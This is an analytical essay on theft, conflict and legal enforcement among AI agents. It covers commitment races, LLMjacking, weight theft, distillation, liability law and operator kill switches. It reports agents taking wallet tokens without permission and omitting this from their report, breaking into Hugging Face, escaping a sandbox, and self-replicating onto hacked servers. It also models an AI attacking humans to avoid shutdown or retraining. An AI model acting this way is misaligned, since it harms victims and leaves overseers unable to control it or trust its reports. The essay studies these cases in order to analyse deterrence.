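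The parties could ban acts of taking instead of the capacity to take. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards. Its version of disarmament is a promise not to take certain actions, such as moving money out of another party's account, and does not require a party to make itself unable to take them. Under a ban on taking, however, the bond has the same attribution problems as retaliation.

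Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose an approach for parties that can't agree on who should get what. In their example, two countries dispute a sea route, and each can either send its navy or make a diplomatic claim. If both send navies, each loses 10. Instead, the countries agree to write their choices on paper, reveal them at the same time, and carry out the outcome their agreement prescribes for that pair. If both write "navy", the agreement prescribes a lottery in which each loses 5.5 on average. The outcomes prescribed for the other pairs also leave each country at least as well off as the real contest would have.

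Two agents could do the same with a program that runs the lottery. They would be as stubborn as before, but their clash would do less damage. This assumes that they would make the same choices on paper as in a real fight, and that the loser couldn't back out.

### Commitments that serve threats

A party that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In the baseline with m = 1, party 1 could move first and bind itself to putting all 100 of its units into arms unless party 2 disarms and hands over 82 of the 100 units it produces.

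If party 2 refuses, the best it can do is spend about 41 units on arms and expect to end up with 17. If it pays, it keeps 18, so it pays and party 1 ends up with 182. The threat is believable only because party 1 can bind itself to it, using the same tool that allowed a split of 100 each. Without that tool, party 2 wouldn't believe the threat, because carrying it out would leave party 1 with only about 41 units, less than the 50 it would get from an ordinary arms race.

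*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) shows that smart contracts can create this kind of credibility by committing a player to act irrationally in some situations. In their model, being able to deploy a contract first never hurts a player, who can always deploy one that commits them to nothing. Smart contracts may suit extortion better than disarmament, because a contract can easily confirm a payment. Carrying out the threat is harder, because the contract would need to control machines outside the blockchain.

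If moving first is so valuable, both parties will hurry to commit. Suppose each binds itself to the 82-unit demand before learning that the other has done the same. Neither demand can be met, so both put everything into arms, produce nothing and end up with zero.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that agents could disastrously lock in incompatible demands if they choose only by expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Kokotajlo's example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do, they crash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AIs, raises the same concern in a research agenda.

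A party known to refuse all threats gives others no reason to threaten it. In the example, party 1 would then get 41 instead of 50. An agent that cares only about consequences will give in to a believable threat unless it expects that giving in once will invite many more demands. It could bind itself to refuse, but party 1 has to learn of this before making its own commitment, so the two parties are again competing to commit first.

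Another proposal is to require a delay before any commitment takes effect, so that each party can withdraw its commitment after seeing the other's. The delay would prevent some conflicts between commitments, though agents might then compete to decide last.

Working out the best response can also be so hard that agents in a hurry would have to guess. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show that once contracts can depend on other contracts without limit, finding the equilibrium is infeasible for large games.

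Commitments can also help a group take from an outsider. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes such an attack on a seller. The attack is named after a model in which one firm commits before the others. Suppose a seller has two copies of an item, which three bidders value at 60, 80 and 100. Normally the top two bidders pay just over 60 each and gain about 20 and 40.

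Now the highest bidder deploys a contract that bids two cents if both other bidders commit to bidding one cent, and otherwise bids just over 60 as before. If they agree, the highest bidder gets one item for two cents and the others draw lots for the second. The middle bidder's average gain rises from 20 to 40, and the lowest bidder's from zero to 30. The seller's revenue, previously about 120, falls to three cents.

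Everyone but the seller gains, so the bidders have no reason to refuse. Landis and Schwartzbach find that the attack fails if some bidders value the items much more than the rest do, unless the leader also promises those bidders a free item. With valuations spread evenly at random, the attack works with high probability as long as bidders outnumber items by less than 53%. They suggest that such attacks may help to predict how advanced AI systems with internet access will behave. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) describes a related attack in which one vendor uses a contract to threaten to cut its price to zero if a rival departs from the agreed price.

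### Language models with contracts

Language models can already negotiate useful contracts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each player proposed a contract that set payments for particular actions. The players voted on the proposals and decided whether to accept the winning contract, and the experiment then enforced the payments automatically. Other versions used repeated play, reputations or a mediator that could act for any player that delegated to it.

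The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Version of the games | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, two versions | 23% and 32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
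| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection made cooperation more common in these games, but less common when players had no mechanism. The models mostly gave self-interest as the reason for their choices, so the contracts didn't depend on goodwill.

However, a contract can raise total earnings and still leave one signer with a poor deal. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the gain from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

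Contracts helped much less in a second set of experiments. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five mechanisms on six models, using 1,535 high-stakes scenarios such as a race to build autonomous weapons. Without a mechanism, the models chose the best outcome for the group 62% of the time. Contracts raised this by only 3 percentage points, while a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each player raised it by 31.

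The difference probably comes partly from how the experiments were designed. Tewolde and colleagues let the players write the contracts and then changed their payoffs to match. Cobben and colleagues only described the mechanisms in the prompt, so a model could still choose an action that broke an agreement described as binding.

In the scenarios based on Chicken, contracts raised the share that ended in a crash from 6% to 38%, and non-binding messages raised it to 26%. A player who believes the other has to swerve does best by driving straight. Often both models reasoned this way, and each broke its own promise to swerve while relying on the other's.

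## What there is to take: compute, energy, money and information

The treaties and contracts described so far protect goods for which one party's gain is the other's loss. Economists call such goods rival. Computing power (compute), energy and money are all rival. When a thief takes a dollar, for example, the owner no longer has it. Information is different because someone who copies a customer list leaves the original in place. The owner loses only exclusivity, the advantage of being the only one to have it.

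### When the thief's gain and the owner's loss differ

Let a be what a successful theft is worth to the thief, and b what it costs the owner. (In the earlier attack threshold, b stood for the attacker's gain.) The thief spends g on attack while the owner spends h on defence. With the simplest ratio form, which Skaperdas and Vaidya use for most of their work, the theft succeeds with probability g/(g + h). The thief therefore expects to gain

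a × g/(g + h) − g

and the owner expects to lose

b × g/(g + h) + h

Each side spends until one more unit of spending brings in, or saves, one unit. For the thief this happens when ah/(g + h)² = 1, and for the owner when bg/(g + h)² = 1. It follows that h/g = b/a, so each side spends in proportion to what it has at stake. The theft then succeeds with probability a/(a + b), and the two sides spend a total of ab/(a + b). The table shows the results when the thief stands to gain 100.

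| Owner's loss (b) | Thief spends | Owner spends | Chance of theft | Combined gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 91% | +73 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 | 67% | 0 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% | −50 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 83 | 9% | −173 |

Money belongs in the third row. The thief gains what the owner loses, so a = b and the only waste is the 50 units of effort. The thief also puts in the most effort when a = b. If b is lower, the owner puts up little resistance, so the thief needs less effort. If b is higher, the owner's defences make further effort pointless.

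The first row fits data that its owner doesn't need to keep secret. Suppose an agent measures soil moisture to run a farm, and a distant farm copies the measurements. The copying doesn't reduce the first farm's harvest, so b is close to zero. If a competitor copied the same data to undercut the farm's prices, b would be much larger. So b depends on both the information and who takes it. Whenever a is more than twice b, the two parties together are better off than if nobody had stolen or defended anything, although the owner is still worse off.

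The owner of a stolen secret or credential can lose far more than the thief gains. A stolen password might sell for a few dollars, while its owner has to investigate the break-in, replace other passwords and perhaps rebuild systems. A trading strategy can lose most of its value once two traders use it, because they compete away each other's profits. In such cases theft destroys value, in addition to using up effort on both sides.

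These differences also change how much protection is worth buying. If the owner can fortify first, as in the simplified version of Grossman and Kim's model, keeping the thief out costs θa, and the owner chooses full security when

θ ≤ b/(2a)

For money, this limit is the familiar 1/2. Full security is worthwhile up to θ = 5 when b is ten times a, but only up to θ = 0.05 when b is a tenth of a. The earlier limit for attacks that destroy part of what they seize, 1/(2φ), is the same formula with a = φb.

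However, owners count only their own losses. A company that stores medical records may lose little if they leak, even though the patients lose a lot, so it will tend to protect the records too lightly.

A gap between a and b leaves room for a deal. If a is above b, the owner can sell a licence at any price between the two. If b is above a, the thief may gain more by threatening to take than by taking. In the last row of the table, using the secret is worth 100 to the thief, but the owner would pay up to 1,000 to prevent it. But a ransom for information is hard to enforce, because a thief who has already made a copy can't prove that no copies remain.

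### What a thief can carry off

A thief gains little from a valuable asset he can't keep. An intruder in a data centre, for example, can control its machines from a distance but can't move them, and the owner can disconnect them. At the rental prices given earlier, a server with two high-end AI processors provides at most about $190 worth of computing a day, so an intruder who is cut off after one day gains no more than that from it, however much the server cost to buy.

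| Prize | What the thief can do | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Working data centre | Use it remotely until someone notices | Cut the power, the network or the intruder's account |
| Electricity | Use it only where the hijacked machine stands | Disconnect the machine |
| Rented computing or AI access | Start using it as soon as it has the key | Cancel the key or cap spending |
| Cryptocurrency | Move it within seconds or minutes | Very little, unless an exchange freezes it |
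| Model weights | Copy them in minutes or hours | Nothing that recalls the copy |

An owner who shuts down a whole data centre to cut off a thief also stops its own work there, which pushes b further above a.

Electricity is probably the hardest of these to steal on a large scale. An agent that wanted much more of it would have to compete for grid connections and supply contracts. It could do this by paying more, which is ordinary trade, or by lobbying and suing, which count as arming in the broad sense.

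Chips are easier to steal before they are installed. Thieves have taken more than $100 million worth of data-centre equipment in transit since June 2026, according to *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026). In one case, a driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a site in Georgia, and $13 million worth of equipment disappeared. A $10 million server rack bound for Texas also vanished, after someone tampered with its GPS tracker.

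People carried out these thefts, apparently for the resale value. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* that AI-related cargo thefts tracked by the firm Overhaul have risen 34% since 2024, while the value of the stolen goods has more than doubled. The article also cites a forecast of $2.7 trillion in worldwide AI spending this year. At that level of spending, $100 million is less than a hundredth of one percent of the total, so owners are still keeping nearly all of their hardware.

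### Why compute can feed further taking

Compute is both a prize and a means of fighting. An agent that captures a processor can use it to look for the next one to capture. Land works the same way in Hirshleifer's model of conflict, where captured land helps its holder take more, and no division of land is stable once m, the decisiveness of conflict, reaches 1.

The loop is weaker if part of the compute can't change hands. Suppose two sides start with half of the compute each, m = 1, and side 1 always devotes a 10% larger fraction of its compute to fighting. A fraction s of all compute is seizable, and each side keeps its half of the rest whatever happens. Side 1's share, R, then settles where

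R = (1 − s)/2 + s × 1.1R/(1.1R + 1 − R)

If half of the compute can be seized, side 1 ends up with 52% of the total. If 90% can be seized, it ends up with 68%, and if all of it can, side 1 takes everything. Keeping compute in buildings that owners can guard and unplug therefore stops a small lead from growing into a large one.

The time it takes to notice an intruder matters for the same reason. Suppose each hijacked server captures another one every ten days. If owners cut off intruders after eight days, each server captures 0.8 others on average, and a raider that starts with 100 servers captures about 400 more before the chain dies out. If owners take twelve days, each server captures 1.2 others, and the twentieth generation of captures contains about 3,800 servers. Growth would eventually slow as the raider ran out of vulnerable machines.

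A captured machine is useful in this way only if the agent can run on it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* showed models breaking into deliberately vulnerable servers and copying themselves onto them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a self-spreading program that already had full access to machines with AI processors got its own model running on them in 22 of 32 attempts.

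Stolen money can also fund further taking, since it buys compute. But a thief who wants to spend it on servers has to find a willing supplier, who may ask for identification.

### Hijacked servers and stolen AI access

The older way to profit from a hijacked server is to mine cryptocurrency on it, which means doing calculations that a blockchain rewards with new coins. The coins are often worth much less than the computing costs, so mining may appeal mainly to someone who doesn't pay the bill. If, for example, a server costs its owner $100 a day and mines $10 worth of coins in that time, then a is 10 and b is 100.

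AI agents may be taking over some of this work. Antipov (2026), in *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* (roughly, "One order, 100,000 actions"), describes instructions that researchers intercepted with a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service. They were for an agent that would run on other people's AI services, break into servers and install mining software, using stolen compute to steal more. In one mode, called Skynet, it could take up to 100,000 steps without human involvement. The researchers found no confirmed victims, and the agent had found nothing to exploit in the three earlier attempts in its history.

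Criminals have already cost companies a lot of money by finding or stealing their access keys and using them to run AI models, a practice known as LLMjacking. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions on exposed AI services between December 2025 and January 2026, or about 970 a day. The attackers formed an organised supply chain that found open services, checked that they worked and sold access to them.

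Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) gives the largest sums, drawing on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's security business, investigated. As Muncaster reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before they shut the thieves out. Cryptocurrency mining usually runs up a victim's losses more slowly. Google expects that criminals will now prefer stealing AI access over mining.

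A taker can gain far less than the victim loses. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a reseller that left a company with almost $1 million in model costs while charging its own customers about $60 a month for unlimited access. The reseller would have needed roughly 16,000 monthly payments to collect as much as the victim owed. Its customers presumably got more than $60 worth of use each, but unlimited access gave them no reason to economise, so they probably used a lot of computing for things they wouldn't have paid for. The bill overstates the waste, though, because part of it would have been the AI provider's profit.

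These thefts of AI services happened fast. In one case, thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of more than 17 a second. One attacker repeatedly created and deleted temporary accounts to evade the controls, and watched the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing. Some victims had never turned on the AI services that the thieves used. A spending cap would have limited the loss.

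In these cases, people chose the targets and kept the proceeds, even if software sent the requests. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, told Sugue's publication that attackers want AI for an advantage in scale over defenders. He said they get that advantage partly by stealing access. If so, each stolen key makes the next attack cheaper, and securing an account protects other companies as well as its owner.

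### When an agent did the taking

In at least one documented case, an AI agent took money on its own initiative. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that had to get a trading app working on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. The model needed tokens to pay the fees. After failing to get free ones, it wrote a program that checked 362 wallets whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were public. One wallet had enough tokens, and the model spent some of them without permission.

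The tokens had little cash value, so b was close to zero. According to its internal logs, the model considered whether it had permission and decided that spending them was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It left the unauthorised spending out of its final report, and OpenAI found out three months later during an audit.

The sum is trivial, but the reasoning matters for the model of theft. An agent that takes whenever it thinks b is low will often misjudge b, because the owner usually knows more about how much harm a loss would do. The agent also has a reason to underestimate b when taking helps it finish a task. OpenAI concluded that a model can replace the account holder's permission with its own judgement about harm.

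Agents have taken information too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got around internet restrictions during a security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used exposed credentials and security flaws to read private data and run code on the company's servers. In both cases, the agents were trying to get something that would help with a task, rather than build up reserves of their own.

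### Stolen weights and copied models

A model's weights are the most valuable information many AI companies own, and a thief can copy them quickly. A one-gigabit connection could transfer the largest model in the self-replication experiments in around 16 minutes. Public reports rarely give a monetary value for stolen weights, so a and b have to be estimated by reasoning about how the thief would use the weights.

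Suppose a company earns 100 from a model that nobody else has. A thief starts selling the same model, the two cut their prices to compete, and each ends up earning 10. The thief gains 10 (a), the owner loses 90 (b), and customers get much of the difference through lower prices. If the thief used the weights only for its own work, it could gain far more and the owner could lose far less. Either way, the thief would need processors to run the model, so stolen weights make compute more valuable to steal.

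A company can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), accuses six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this to American models since at least late 2024. The US agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, partly through resellers that hid where the requests came from.

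The takers here were companies, and they paid for at least some of what they took. At the public GPT-6 Astra price used earlier for the Navier–Stokes work, a billion tokens costs about $50,000. The agencies say the companies saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. According to the advisory, the companies also developed their models faster and spent less on training. The advisory calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. It gives no figure for the American companies' losses.

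Defence is awkward because distillers want the same answers the lab sells, so the lab can't lock them up and still have customers. The agencies recommend looking for suspicious patterns of use and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. Altered answers make the copy less useful, which lowers *a* instead of raising the cost of an attack. But if the lab mistakes an honest customer for a distiller, that customer also gets worse answers without knowing it.

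The dispute over whether distillation is theft is partly about what the seller can forbid. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to companies that break the American labs' terms of use. In a similar dispute, publishers object to the labs' use of their work as training data.

### Who would pay to create information

The positive number in the first row of the contest table assumes that the information already exists. If people expect others to copy it, they may never produce it. Jurcys and Fenwick describe this as the publishers' main economic argument against free use of their work. Publishers argue that people will stop doing creative work if anyone can exploit it without paying. The *New York Times* made a version of this argument in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, warning that AI summaries could remove the need to pay for a newspaper.

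Suppose a database costs 60 to make and would earn its maker 100 if nobody else had it. Ten other agents could each gain 30 from a copy, but if they all had one, the maker would earn only 20. Once the database exists, free copying raises its total value from 100 to 320. But the maker would then lose 40, so it won't build the database, and everyone gets nothing. If each of the ten pays 10 for a licence, the maker earns 120 and each buyer still gains 20. That works only if buyers can't get the data as easily without paying.

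Charging for information can also discourage production, because information is an input as well as a product. Jurcys and Fenwick quote an investor in Suno, an AI music company, who said they probably would not have invested if the company had started out with record-label deals. Suno later settled with Warner and licensed its music. Delaying licensing may have helped Suno get started, but at the labels' expense.

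AI agents could shorten the time a producer has to earn back its costs. If a discovery costs $60 to make and earns $1 a day while only its maker uses it, the maker needs 60 days to break even. If a rival's agent can reproduce the discovery from its visible results in a week, the maker recovers only $7. The maker could respond by working only on discoveries that are easy to hide, such as a better way to run its own servers. That would protect its income, but other agents would have to use their own compute to make the same discoveries.

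## Whether human law ends the anarchy

A publisher can sue an AI company that copies its articles, and a business can sue the owner of an agent that breaks into its servers. Production-appropriation models assume anarchy, so they leave out such lawsuits.

That assumption looks wrong for most AI agents. An agent usually has an owner whom a victim can sue, and it reaches its model, servers and money through accounts that other companies can close. About 700 agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and California sued OpenAI over it that November. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that all the agents belonged to OpenAI, so California knew whom to sue.

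### Adding punishment to the taker's payoff

Suppose an agent takes something worth g to its owner, at a cost of c. Let q be the chance that a court makes the owner pay, and D the amount, which includes giving back what the agent took. The owner then expects

g − c − qD

so taking is unprofitable when

qD ≥ g − c

If g is 100, c is 10 and the court only orders the owner to return the 100, q has to be at least 90%. If the court orders three times that amount, as US antitrust law allows, 30% is enough.

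Even a q of 30% can be hard to reach. Somebody has to trace the theft to the owner and decide that a lawsuit is worth the trouble, and then a court has to rule in their favor. If each of these three steps happens 70% of the time, q is 34%.

Courts also change how much the parties arm. Take the guns-and-butter model with m = 1, and suppose the law secures a share σ of whatever each party produces, while the rest is still up for grabs. Party 1 expects

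V₁ = σ(R − G₁) + (1 − σ) × p₁ × (2R − G₁ − G₂)

When the sides are level, one more unit of arms brings in (1 − σ)(R − G)/(2G). It costs (1 + σ)/2, because each party now bears the full loss on the goods that the law secures. Setting the two equal gives

G = (1 − σ)R/2

With R = 100, each side spends 50 units on arms without a court, 25 if the law secures half of each side's output, and 5 if it secures 90% (σ = 0.9). In the 90% case, even a court that uses a lot of resources can be worth having, because both sides come out ahead as long as it takes less than 45 units from each.

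### Where enforcement fails

The table keeps g at 100 and c at 10, and assumes that a court orders the owner to pay 300. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Who is behind the agent | Chance of paying (q) | Amount paid | Expected payment | Expected profit from taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An established company | 60% | 300 | 180 | −90 |
| An owner with only 50 left | 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| An owner hidden behind resold accounts | 5% | 300 | 15 | 75 |
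| A company whose home courts ignore the judgment | 1% | 300 | 3 | 87 |
| Nobody | 0% | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Bigger fines don't help in the second row, because an owner with 50 left will lose 50 whether the court orders 300 or 3 million.

Human law also has a gap for small losses. If a lawsuit costs $20,000 and the victim has an 80% chance of winning, suing over less than $25,000 loses money on average. An agent that takes $100 from each of 10,000 people collects $1 million, and none of them has a reason to sue alone. Group lawsuits and public officials can help. Hugging Face lost more than $100, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. A nonprofit sued OpenAI anyway in September, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports, and California sued two months later.

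The last row is still hypothetical. Lopez imagines an agent called Lucy that opens a crypto wallet only it controls, copies itself to a rented server and keeps running without an owner. Nobody has documented such an agent, though Lopez argues that no current technology would prevent one. Even Lucy would depend on a hosting company that could close its account. But a court would have nobody to fine, and Lucy could use its wallet to rent another server elsewhere.

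### Who answers for an agent in late 2026

US law does not treat an AI agent as a legal person, so a victim has to find a person or company behind it. The rules for contracts are fairly settled. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human looked at the terms. An owner therefore usually can't escape a bad purchase by pointing out that the agent made it.

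The few cases decided outside the US have had similar results. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange, and the exchange cancelled the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the cancellation broke the contract. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That test works for a program with fixed rules, but it's less clear whose knowledge should count when an agent makes its own plan.

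Theft and hacking are harder cases because liability usually depends on intent. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, carries civil and criminal liability (Alston & Bird, 2026). Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not rely on the statute as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, disagrees and thinks only the first company this happened to could plead ignorance, because everyone now knows what the models can do.

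Each incident strengthens that argument, but no appeals court seems to have ruled on it. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) avoids the problem by relying on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. A California law in force since January 2026 also stops developers and users of AI from arguing in their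 defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case.

The remedy matters as much as the legal theory, because a penalty based on the value of what the agents took would be tiny. They broke in to beat a test, and OpenAI gained almost nothing from it. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state's attorney general is asking for more than that and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices that led to the break-in.

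Victims also have to find out that something happened. *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) summarises the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. Developers must report incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception that materially raises catastrophic risk. Most thefts fall far below these thresholds. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and the company disclosed neither incident until outside researchers found out about it.

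### Operators are faster than courts

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on July 16. It didn't know whose agents had broken in until OpenAI came forward on July 21, a delay that Cameron describes in *The five-day gap*. California filed its complaint on November 16, and a judgment could take years.

An operator can act much sooner. OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI deploys its 'Control Room' system"), each time a job requests more output from the model, the system checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses every request. Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while customer-facing services have separate shutdown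 arrangements.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job. In September an OpenAI agent found a gap in its sandbox and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off 12 minutes after the first successful query and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. At 17 requests a second, the rate in one theft of AI access, an agent makes about 600 requests in 35 seconds and about 150,000 in two and a half hours.

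A slow court can still deter an owner who will be around to pay. At an interest rate of 10%, a fine due in three years is equivalent to about three-quarters of the same fine due today. A shell company with one crypto wallet can disappear before then, but OpenAI can't because it couldn't move its data centres in time.

The two kinds of enforcement work better together, because a court can give an operator who profits from an agent's thefts a reason to stop the agent. Congress is considering a more direct method. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. But Stan cites experts who told Bloomberg that a company may not control every data centre its model runs in. Operators also can't switch off a freely available model running on a thief's own hardware.

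### Making owners pay

The simplest proposal is to make whoever deploys an agent liable for what it does, whether or not they intended it. On October 1, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would hold companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems.

Liability gives owners a reason to spend on safeguards. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and a safeguard that costs 20 cuts this to 2%. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of 80, so it is worth buying. But if victims collect only a fifth of the time, the safeguard saves the owner only 16, which is less than it costs, so the owner won't buy it.

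One objection is that owner liability puts the cost on people who can't foresee what their agents will do. The objection is fair for a shopkeeper who rents an agent to handle invoices, but weaker for the company that trained it. Making the developer pay would put the cost on the party that knows most about the agent, though it could also discourage developers from releasing freely available models that anyone can modify. Compulsory insurance would help when owners can't pay. No form of liability does much about Lucy, or about owners the courts can't reach.

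### Agents built to obey the law

Courts punish theft after it happens, but *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents that won't steal. An earlier forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines such an agent as one that rigorously complies with a set of human laws, interprets them as lawyers do and treats them as if they applied to it the way they would to a person. Ideally, it would comply even if its owner wanted it to break those laws.

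An agent's refusal to break the law works like a large penalty in the taker's payoff that doesn't depend on q, so the agent holds back even if nobody would ever catch its owner. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want proof that agents will refuse to break the law before governments give them official powers. Human officials can refuse illegal orders, and a government that replaced them with obedient software would lose that check.

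AI agents aren't legal persons, so they have no legal duties to follow. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) proposes that the law give them duties without the full rights of a person.

The technical problem is worse, because laws are vague and an agent with a task to finish has an incentive to interpret them in its own favour. The OpenAI agent that spent tokens from a stranger's wallet considered whether it had permission and decided that it did. Hadfield and Koh compare instructing an AI to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation, and conclude that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising. An agent that obeys the law in testing may turn out to have been optimising to pass the test.

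Owners who want to steal will choose an agent that isn't constrained to obey the law, or retrain one that is. But in the best-known break-ins by AI agents so far, including the one at Hugging Face, the owner hadn't asked the agent to commit a crime. Law-abiding agents could have prevented those break-ins, though no one knows how to build such agents reliably.

### Property and contract rights for AI systems

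Under current law, an AI system with its own goals can't own property, sue or enforce a promise, and people may switch it off or retrain it whenever they like. Salib and Goldstein want private-law rights for AIs for this reason. They model the current situation as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and such an AI. The payoffs in this version are illustrative, with the humans' payoff first.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
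|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI alone | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| Humans attack | 70, 0 | 20, 20 |

For the humans, attacking means shutting the AI down or retraining it. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other holds back (70 instead of 50) or attacks (20 instead of 0), so both attack and each ends up with 20.

Suppose the AI has the right to make contracts, own what it earns and sue people who harm it. The two sides can then trade if they leave each other alone. If trade is worth an extra 30 to each, peace is worth 80, more than the 70 from a surprise attack, so neither side gains by breaking it. Salib and Goldstein emphasize small, repeated deals most, because each side can test the other without risking much. They are more doubtful that a right to humane treatment alone would make people safer, because it creates no gains for the two sides to share.

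The argument depends heavily on the sizes of the payoffs. In the example, trade has to be worth more than 20 to each side. If human work loses its value, the AI's gain from trade could fall below that. If the AI becomes strong enough that a surprise attack is worth 90, an extra 30 from trade is no longer enough. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium after the change, because neither side wants to be the only peaceful one. A legislature could also repeal the rights, so an AI might not count on them.

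Copying is another problem, because if each copy of an AI could own property, a developer could create a million new claimants in an afternoon. Lopez cites a September essay by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI and rejects this whole approach. The essay argues that AI should remain a tool and never come to think of itself as anything more.

There are also practical arguments for recognising AI property. An AI with its own savings has something for a court to take, which fills the empty last row of the enforcement table. Refusing to recognise AI property may also fail to stop AI systems from dealing with one another, and agents that can't go to court might find their own enforcers. Skaperdas and Vaidya explain that organised crime grows where the state won't enforce deals, as in the drug trade, and that mafias enforce contracts expensively and crudely. They cite an estimate that a surge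 in mafia activity in two regions of southern Italy cut output per person by 16%.

### Lawsuits and lobbying

Even where courts work, conflict continues through lawsuits and lobbying. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that economists are wrong to treat the cost of enforcing property rights as minor. Military spending alone was about 2.3% of the world's output in 2023. By comparison, the economic distortion from taxes, a standard topic in economics courses, is estimated at 0.5% to 2.5% of GDP.

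They adapt the contest success function to a courtroom. Write E₁ and E₂ for the evidence and argument that each side produces. Party 1's odds of winning are then

p₁/p₂ = [π/(1 − π)] × [ψ/(1 − ψ)] × (E₁/E₂)^m

where π is the judge's initial leaning towards party 1, and ψ is how far the facts help its case. Suppose the judge is neutral (π = 0.5), m is 1 and the facts favour party 1 by four to one (ψ = 0.8). If party 2 produces ten times as much evidence and argument, party 1 wins only 29% of the time, despite being in the right. A court that is better at recognising the truth, with ψ = 0.95, raises this to 66%.

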